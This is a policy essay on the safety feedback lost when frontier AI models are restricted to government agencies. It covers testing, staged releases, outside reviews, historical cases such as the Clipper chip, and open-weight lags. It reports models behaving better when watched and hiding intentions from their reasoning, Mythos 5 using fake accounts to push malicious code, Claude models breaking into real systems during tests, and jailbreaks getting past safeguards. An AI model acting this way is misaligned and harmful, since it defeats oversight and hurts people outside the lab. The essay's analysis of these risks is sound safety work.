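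Public use helps with this to some extent, because real conversations contain fewer signs of a test. But a model might also behave well whenever the developer could be recording, which on a public service is nearly always. Or it might misbehave only when it has an unusual opportunity, such as control over a company's servers, which ordinary users won't give it. Developers also rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to recognize deception, and a model that left its intentions out of that reasoning would be much harder to catch. In all these cases *d* is close to zero, so dividing by it gives a very long wait, however many users there are.

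None of this supports making agencies the only users. If a model behaves worse where nobody is checking, it is a bad idea to confine it to a classified network whose logs the developer can't read. The agency can do its own checks, but it would need people who can recognize this kind of deception, and most of them work for the developers.

### What evidence would settle the question

On present evidence, a developer that restricts a model to agencies loses knowledge that matters for safety, especially about rare faults, jailbreaks and uses nobody planned for. How much it loses is much less certain. The loss would be small if agencies and partners find nearly all the serious faults anyway, but nobody has published figures showing whether they do.

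Developers could supply some of these figures now. Their logs show how often certain faults occur in public use, and they know how many complaints they received about each. Dividing complaints by occurrences would give an estimate of *d* for ordinary users, which people currently have to guess. For every staged release, developers could also publish which serious faults they learned of from their own staff, government testers, partners and the public. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If partners reported most of what the public later found during that time, that would be a strong argument that a restricted release loses little.

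The Pentagon could run a more direct comparison, because its staff and the public have used some of the same models. Researchers could run the same automated checks on samples of Gemini conversations from GenAI.mil and Google's consumer service, then compare the faults. If the Pentagon's sample contained almost every serious kind of fault found in the public one, that would suggest agencies are adequate testers. If whole categories of serious faults were missing from it, critics of restricted access would have their strongest evidence so far.

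Someone with a clearance has to count the failures in classified use. An inspector general's office could run the same checks over secret logs and release only the totals, which would show how often a model failed without disclosing what anyone asked it. The inspectors should also count how many of those failures reached the developer. If almost none did, opening the logs to cleared reviewers would do more for safety than adding another hundred thousand government users.

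## Whether testing and limited release can replace public use

Some faults are too dangerous to leave for the public to discover, so developers and officials look for faults in other ways. Government evaluators test models before release, selected companies use them early, and outside reviewers study a developer's internal evidence. Whether these people find most of the faults the public would find depends on who they are, what they are allowed to examine and whom they are allowed to tell.

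### Government testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements let CAISI study models before and after release. NIST says specialists from other agencies send in feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

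CAISI's testers can use an unrestricted version of a model to measure how much damage it could do in a cyberattack if someone got past its refusals. Customers can't measure this if the public version declines to help, because they learn only that it declines.

Government testers, however, mostly look for threats to national security. A tester measuring hacking skill would have had little reason to notice the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Tests on an unrestricted version also can't show whether the public version's safeguards work, so testers need time with both.

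Fable 5 offers a rough comparison between testing and public use. It underwent thousands of hours of testing before launch, but Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the release. The testers may have seen similar tricks and thought them tolerable, but the officials who forced the model offline clearly did not see the jailbreak as a known and accepted weakness.

Outsiders know little about what CAISI found in its more than 40 evaluations, because NIST's announcement gave only the number. CAISI is unlikely to publish more if it follows the reported instruction, noted by De Mooy, to stop publishing results. The public learned of CAISI's favorable opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic. Without the results, outsiders can't judge how well CAISI's testing substitutes for public use by comparing the faults it found with those that turned up later in public use.

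### Tests that a model can recognize

A good test result is hard to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this. Records of real use would help, but a developer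 doesn't have them if it can't see how its customers use a model.

The developer in that case was a bystander, so testing can also harm people outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards. Removing them makes a test more informative, but it also makes setup mistakes more dangerous.

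### What early users report back

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for limited release. RUSI recounts that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to become good enough for propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI published smaller versions of the model first, so anyone could study a weaker relative of the full model while they waited. It also shared the model with selected partners. In 2026 programs such as Project Glasswing, by contrast, a few organizations get the strongest version and the public may get nothing related to it for weeks.

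Partners use a model for serious work, often with its developer's engineers on call, and they report problems in technical detail. But the published results of Glasswing mostly concern flaws the model found in other people's software, not flaws in the model itself. One of the few exceptions is that Daniel Stenberg rejected more than half the reports he reviewed for curl, which gives some idea of how often the model raises false alarms.

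There is even less public evidence from the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI has not said what the participating companies found, or whether their reports led to any of the changes it made before launch.

Partners also can't test everything the public will use. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, so they never encountered the blocks that Fable's users did. They couldn't have told Anthropic that those blocks stopped harmless requests, or that a simple rewording got past them. RUSI adds that some security researchers in such programs don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they may test. A report that the model helped with an attack is hard to interpret if the researcher doesn't know which safeguards are on.

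A limited release is a weak test of public safeguards unless the developer gives some partners the public version and asks them to attack it.

### What outside reviewers learn from private evidence

An outside reviewer can also examine what the developer already knows. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about one danger, the automation of AI research, and said it expected the company to update its public report (METR, 2026).

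The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the internal version of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

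The three reviewers changed one judgment after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. They came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their access was still modest, since they relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that from October six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly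 crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

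Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and rival companies could copy safety methods that work. Publishing the evidence also helps people judge whether the investigation was thorough or the reviewer was too friendly to the company, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

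Even preparing for a review can expose a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

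The company had evidence of the break-in for seven months without knowing it. No customer was involved, so public complaints would not have helped. A search of the right files found the break-in quickly. Outside review can therefore be better than public use at finding faults that leave a trace in the developer's own records. But METR's staff at Anthropic can't read conversations that Anthropic itself can't see, including everything the Pentagon typed into Claude on classified networks.

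### The Clipper chip

The US government has used selected experts to vouch for a secret technology before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls and data. Its cipher, Skipjack, was a classified NSA design. The government kept a copy of each chip's secret key, an arrangement called key escrow, so that police with legal authority could listen in.

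To reassure the public, the government invited outside experts to examine the Skipjack cipher and report their findings. They needed security clearances, and six of the 11 people invited declined. The other five first met on June 21 and published the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) on July 28. They concluded there was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack within 30 to 40 years by trying every key, or that anyone would find a shortcut.

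The panel had about five weeks, close to the 30 days that the June 2026 order allows. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so the panel mainly checked how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, though it also ran its own tests on an NSA supercomputer. It left the key-escrow system, parts of which were still being designed, for a later report.

The flaw was in key escrow. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described it in 1994 in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. It worked like this:

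1. Each conversation had its own temporary key. The sender's chip encrypted a copy of that key and put it in a 128-bit field, together with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors. It then encrypted the whole field.
2. The police could decrypt the field, use the serial number to get the chip's secret key from two government agencies, and so recover the conversation's key.
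3. The receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a valid field. But it did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not check whether the field held the right copy. It could check only the checksum.
4. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheat could keep trying random fields on their own chip until one passed, then send it with the message.
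5. The receiver's chip accepted the message as normal. A wiretapper who decrypted the field found only random bits.

The search took 65,536 tries on average. Blaze's prototype needed about 38 milliseconds for an encryption call, and if each try took as long, the average search would have lasted about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait at the start of a phone call but manageable for someone encrypting files. NIST (1994) replied in June that the technology still met its basic design objective of giving users strong security while letting police benefit from lawful wiretaps. The flaw did not harm ordinary users' privacy, but it let a determined criminal use a strong government cipher while avoiding the wiretaps the system was designed to allow.

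The panel had said Skipjack had to stay secret partly because people who knew the cipher could build devices that evaded key escrow. Blaze evaded escrow without knowing the cipher, using only the device's standard interface.

### What Clipper shows about AI models

Blaze had access to Clipper that ordinary members of the public did not, though the case is often told as one of the public finding what secret experts missed. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample devices, and agreed that he could publish his results. This was a limited release to an expert who chose his own question. The central idea, however, came from a public discussion. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff, who had pointed out in an internet newsgroup that January that the checksum might be open to this kind of guessing.

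The panel was also right about the part it judged. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. Within about a week, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) showed how to break a version that left out three of the 320 XOR operations, which combine bits, but not Skipjack itself. Selected experts with secret access can therefore reach sound conclusions, but the public may take their approval of one part as approval of the whole system. People could make the same mistake if officials announced that an AI model had passed a classified hacking test.

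The Clipper case supports giving skilled outsiders access to a complete AI product, with freedom to choose what they test and to publish what they find. It is much weaker evidence on whether a developer needs millions of users. One person with one device could prove that Clipper had a flaw because its designers could state exactly which fields a chip should accept. Nobody can write such a rule for good medical advice, and a fault that appears once in ten million conversations may never appear in one researcher's tests. Clipper also behaved the same way whether or not someone was testing it, which may not be true of an AI model.

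### Proposals for recovering lost feedback

Several proposals would restore some of what a developer loses when it keeps a model from the public.

| Proposal | Feedback it would restore | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centers as assessors | Independent checks on official tests | Faults that appear only in everyday use |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | A wider range of users and tasks | Curious amateurs and real attackers |
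| Incident reports with secrets removed | Complaints from classified users | Faults that users don't notice |
| Cleared independent researchers | Independent research, and monitoring if they can read the logs | Tasks that agencies never give the model |
| A fixed date for wider release | All the public channels, after a delay | Use of any capability that stays blocked |

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Another of the proposed centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses, hosted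 the Clipper panel's meetings.

These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI developers whose models they would assess. But they do depend on the government, and a center funded by Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its test is poor. The extra step would also take time. The federation thinks the delay is manageable, but even one week would use almost a quarter of the 30 days.

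It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. That would make the selection of partners fairer, but it would improve feedback only if the criteria brought in different kinds of users. Twenty more security companies would mostly repeat one another's work, while a rural hospital, a school district and a translation agency would give the model tasks those companies would not think of. The criteria could also require partners to report faults and to let the developer's monitoring software examine some of their conversations with the model.

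Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize a secret document, and the model treats two people with the same surname as one person. The report could leave out the names and the subject but include the model's version, the kind of task, the mistake, and whether the analyst noticed the mistake before acting on the summary. An engineer without a clearance could then write a harmless document about two people named Miller and try to reproduce the fault. De Mooy mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. That would help Congress supervise agencies, but the engineers who can fix the model need the reports too.

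Such reports depend on somebody noticing the fault. Cleared researchers could look for unnoticed faults if they were allowed to read classified logs. They should be free to choose their questions, as Blaze was, and have access to secrets, as the Clipper panel did. Officials should have to justify anything they remove from the published results. Recruiting these researchers could be slow because clearances take time and, as the Clipper invitations showed, some of the best people will not accept the restrictions.

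A fixed release date would restore the most feedback. Under De Mooy's proposal for release by default, a restriction would delay public feedback rather than end it. Automatic release would be reckless where the dangers are most serious, and her proposal lets officials impose conditions or limit deployment. But the public still couldn't discover how a blocked capability, such as Fable's hacking skills, fails.

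### How to tell whether a restricted release was enough

Before any public release, developers could make a first estimate of how many serious faults a model has by comparing the faults that two groups find separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose official testers find 30 serious faults and trusted partners find 40, with 24 on both lists. The partners found 80% of the testers' faults. If they also found 80% of all serious faults, there are about 50 in total, and the two groups together have found 46 of them.

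If only six faults were on both lists, the partners would have found 20% of the testers' faults. The estimated total would be 200, of which the two groups together would have found 64.

The method assumes that the groups work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both groups are professionals who probably overlook the same faults, so their findings overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to delay wider use, but a low one doesn't prove that the model is ready.

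A stronger test needs to end with a public release. The developer would give an outside body its list of known serious faults, then release the same version of the model with the same safeguards. The developer would search public conversations and complaints for serious faults for perhaps 90 days, and the outside body would decide which were serious without knowing which were already on the list. If 15 of the 60 serious faults found in public use were new, the restricted release would have missed a quarter of them. If all 60 were already on the list, the share missed would probably be below 5%, by the rule used earlier for rare faults. The developer would have to repeat the test with several models, because one good result could be luck.

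Nobody can run this test on a government-only model, because it is never released to the public. The best available evidence would come from similar models that the developer first restricted and later released. If agencies and partners missed a quarter of the serious faults in those models before release, an agency using the government-only model should expect that at least a quarter of that model's serious faults have not been found.

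## Whether a government lead could last or become exclusive

When an agency is the only user of a model, nobody else can find the faults it misses. So far, outsiders have not had to wait long. A public model of the same class as Mythos Preview came out at least 51 days after the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 became public 13 days after the first partners got it. Google also took 13 days with Gemini 4 Argon, releasing it to partners on September 30, 2026, and to everyone on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

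A government's lead could grow from weeks to years only if the developer kept its model off the market and every rival fell behind or held back too. Both conditions are unlikely at present for a model that is safe enough to sell, but more likely for models that developers are afraid to release.

### Why developers want to sell their best models

Frontier developers pay for chips and data centers long before a model earns anything, and government contracts would not cover the cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a year) above $65 billion in August 2026. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Even if the Pentagon spent all of that in one year, it would equal about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue. To replace Anthropic's other customers, the government would have to spend close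 to the $76.5 billion that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program in 2024.

A developer could instead sell its older models to the public and reserve the newest for agencies. This works only while no competitor sells the public a better model. If Anthropic held back a model and OpenAI sold one just as good, Anthropic would lose business while it waited. So the leading developers would all have to hold back at about the same time, which they might do if officials asked them to or if they all feared the same danger.

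Slow approval and installation also shorten any lead agencies have. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the Pentagon's unclassified portal eight weeks after the public got it, and that was quick by Pentagon standards.

### How quickly others catch up

Governments have the least control over competitors that are open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the frontier by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

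The 93-day figure is how far behind users of open models were that day. It slightly overstates how long Fable 5.1 had stayed ahead of them, because Kimi's weights had already come out on November 4, when the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Major open-weight releases since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at release.

Other methods give similar results for general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

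Hacking skill matters more to an agency like the NSA, and open models have lagged somewhat further behind closed ones in that area. In October, Epoch AI's Barry put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That fell between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and Mythos Preview (165 in April). The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

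| Measure | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, American models only, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Simulated attacks on harder networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when its weights came out |

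The July and December results on simulated attacks come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on practice networks. One of the longer attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

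*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that this progress had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That was slightly premature. CAISI found that the best open model at the time was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and AISI warned that its own results did not predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump to Mythos Preview.

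Models similar to Mythos Preview appeared within months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in late September, said such models had "now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a rival's model dangerous, but AISI, which has no such reason, reported an even bigger advance. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new practice networks. Kimi's weights came out 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners.

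These dates allow a rough estimate of how long a government lead would last. Suppose an agency gets a model like Fable 5.1, trusted partners get it 30 days later, and the public gets it 13 days after that. If an open-weight model matches it 64 days after the public release, the agency has been ahead of people who use open models for 107 days. With a model like Mythos 5, a 30-day head start on the partners would give the agency 178 days. A lead in one particular capability therefore lasts about four to six months, even if the American developer never sells that capability to the public.

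An agency could still stay ahead for years by getting each new model early. No single capability would remain exclusive for long, but the agency would always have something others lacked. This rolling lead is valuable to spies, who need to break into a network only once. It is less useful for seizing lasting power, because opponents would soon have any tool the agency used against them.

The calculation also depends heavily on Chinese developers. If they stopped publishing weights, the general lag would almost double, from 93 days to Ergo's 177. American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights, though it could punish Americans who host or use them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open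 software, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

A ban would mostly hurt American defenders. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading American models refused to help. Even with a ban, foreign attackers could have kept downloading the model.

### Models that never leave the company

All of these lags start when a closed model goes on sale or reaches outside partners, so they leave out the time when only the developer has it. That period could become much longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than two dozen people, reports that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to the article, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the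 ones on sale, and internal tests found these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

If both companies hold back their best models, that could lengthen a government lead more than any other development now in prospect. Each would be under less pressure to sell, because it wouldn't lose customers to the other's best model. Open-weight developers would also find it harder to catch up, since they could no longer study the strongest closed models or train on their answers.

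Agencies could then become the only outside users. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, the June executive order already gives them a route to early access, and they want the models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August on the NSA's leading role in the new testing program.

Whether developers would agree to give a model only to government agencies depends on which risk they fear. The restriction is a reasonable way to prevent misuse by criminals, but if developers fear that the model itself would deceive its users or escape their control, an agency is no safer a customer than a bank. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and keeping it inside the NSA doesn't make it safe either. An agency may be a worse customer than a bank, because the developer often can't see what happens on a classified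 network.

A developer can also earn more by running the model itself and selling the results than by serving a single government customer. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof is public even though the model is not. Companies could likewise keep a model private and sell the drug designs or engineering work it produces.

An unreleased model also does not necessarily give its holder a large advantage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding but the company did not plan to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions like this, and the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

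### Scarce chips and dangerous skills

A shortage of chips could also keep the public from using a new model. Suppose the model needs ten times as much computing per answer as its predecessor, so that chips that once handled 500 million requests a day can handle only 50 million. A thousand agency staff making 50 requests each would use 50,000 of those, or 0.1 percent, so the shortage would hardly affect them. But a developer short of chips can also raise its prices, and a bank or a drug company can pay as much as an agency. A shortage alone would therefore probably limit the model to rich customers, including agencies.

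Fear of misuse has already led developers to withhold particular skills while selling the rest of the model. By September, Astra, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-5.6, had reached the highest cyber danger level in the company's internal framework, which Sol had not. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

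If each new model has more dangerous skills, the list of withheld skills will probably grow. The public would still have the newest model, but with more of its skills withheld each time. For now, private security teams can apply for access to the restricted skills, so government agencies don't have exclusive access.

### What the law could compel

No existing American law clearly lets the government take a private company's model and forbid everyone else to use it, though several could achieve part of this.

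Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can demand a license, attach conditions to it and punish violations, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could might respond to the next order by serving only Americans. Export controls are therefore better suited to creating an American-only model than a government-only one. The rules also generally exempt published technology, so they are of little use for restricting weights already on the internet.

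The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put orders for national defense ahead of a company's other work. The government could use it to make a developer serve an agency first, and in a severe shortage it could try to reserve chips or data centers. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. But the government has to pay for what it orders, a priority order does not bar the developer from selling to others, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

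It is also unclear whether the government could use the act to force a company to remove a model's limits, as Hegseth threatened to do in February. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that it does not supply a version of Claude without refusals. The government could reply that developers already make versions with reduced safeguards for their own staff and for official testers.

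The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency decides that publishing it would harm national security, even if the inventor received no government money. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and the inventor can seek compensation. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against two civilian encryption inventions, then dropped both within months after the inventors complained publicly. An AI developer can largely avoid the act by keeping its methods as trade secrets and never applying for a patent. If it did apply, an order would cover the invention in the application, not the weights of a finished model.

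Classification is the strongest form of secrecy, but the main executive order governing it, issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. An official therefore can't simply classify a model that a company built with its own money.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper printed similar information.

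Congress could extend the nuclear approach to AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favors the idea, which makes its account of the obstacles more persuasive. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

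Licensing the release of finished models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because weights are more instructions to a machine than a message to people. They acknowledge that their main precedent is weak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export limits on his encryption software and won in the lower courts, but the case never produced a binding ruling. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new statute before any agency licenses models.

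The easiest way to create a government-only model is an ordinary contract in which an agency pays a developer to train a model on secret documents and the developer agrees not to provide it to anyone else. Officials could classify the model without a new law because it would be information produced for the government. If both sides are content, a court is unlikely ever to review the arrangement. This would work well for a specialized copy of an existing model. For a new frontier model, the agency would have to pay enough to replace the revenue the developer would have earned from all its other customers.

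### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, once had a major invention to itself. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. James Ellis of GCHQ explained in an internal paper in January 1970 that the receiver could instead publish a key that only locks messages and keep a different key that unlocks them.

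Ellis did not have a working mathematical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, based on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced a method like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ had the idea almost seven years before Stanford published it, and had Cocks's method less than four years before the MIT announcement. Independent discovery ended the lead, but GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

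GCHQ seems to have gained little from being first, partly because the methods required a lot of computing power for the machines of the time. The public missed several years of work by people who would have seen other uses for the methods. Diffie and Hellman also described digital signatures, which let a receiver verify who sent a message and now protect software updates and bank payments. Ellis and his colleagues apparently missed that use, and they also lost most of the credit for their discovery.

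The case suggests that a government can keep its own secret for decades but can't stop others from finding the same thing. Cost should make an AI lead last longer, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while Diffie and Hellman needed little more than time and paper. But Diffie and Hellman did not know that anyone had succeeded, whereas AI developers watch one another closely, use similar methods and, on the evidence of 2026, catch up in months.

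### GPS and the deliberate error

The US military built the Global Positioning System and at first gave civilians a less accurate signal. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. From March 1990, the Air Force added small errors to the timing of the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. Military receivers could remove the errors, but a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 meters. President Bill Clinton ended the practice at midnight on May 1, 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate.

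The military was ahead for about ten years, except during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. It had too few military GPS receivers then, so soldiers used civilian ones and the Air Force switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian signal.

By 2000 the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal were protecting very little. A radio station at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, and the US Coast Guard was doing this for ships. Russia's rival system had no deliberate error. The US military had also learned to deny the civilian signal in one region without degrading it elsewhere. In the meantime, civilians had paid for correction equipment or gone without the extra accuracy. A car navigator that is off by 100 meters can easily pick the wrong street, so useful navigation for drivers came later than it could have.

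Selective availability in GPS was more like Fable 5's blocked subjects than like a secret model. The public could use GPS but not at its full accuracy, and people with enough skill found ways around the limit. The Coast Guard's corrections helped sailors get around it, and open-weight models now help hackers get around limits on AI models in roughly the same way.

But the government owned the GPS satellites, so the president could end the restriction with one decision. AI models belong to companies, and several of them would have to make the same choice. Clinton also took less of a risk because the military could still jam the signal on a battlefield. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. Officials therefore have a better reason to hesitate over releasing a dangerous AI skill than they had over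 GPS.

### Does a government-only frontier model exist?

As of December 2026, no government-only frontier model, beyond an edition of a public one, is publicly documented.

Mythos Preview comes closest to being exclusive to the government, but dozens of companies had it as well as the NSA. DefenseScoop's Vincent wrote in September of "military-tuned frontier AI models", which fits editions such as ChatGPT Mil. Biddle (2026) revealed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", after The Intercept sued for the records. A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more capable, and the request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered.

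The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such model exists, since an agency would probably classify it. A secretly fine-tuned copy of a public model would be easy to hide. A separate frontier model would be much harder to hide because it would need a great many chips and a large staff. Outsiders could watch for several signs that exclusivity is growing:

- The wait for public release could lengthen from 13 days to more than three months. By then people might be able to download an equally capable Chinese model, so a longer restriction would be hard to defend as a head start for American hospitals and banks.
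- A developer's safety report could name an agency as a user of a model that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic's report on Model 2 shows that such documents sometimes cover unreleased models.
- The Commerce Department could issue an export license that lists only agencies. Its June list for Mythos 5 had more than 100 institutions and included large companies.
- Private security teams could lose access to restricted hacking skills while agencies keep it. In October Anthropic moved the other way.
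- Federal spending records could show payments to one developer in the billions. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under its best-known OpenAI contract by March 2026, though a secret program might not appear in the records at all.
- The open-weight lag could start to grow, particularly if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Anyone can check this from public test scores, without help from the government or the developers.
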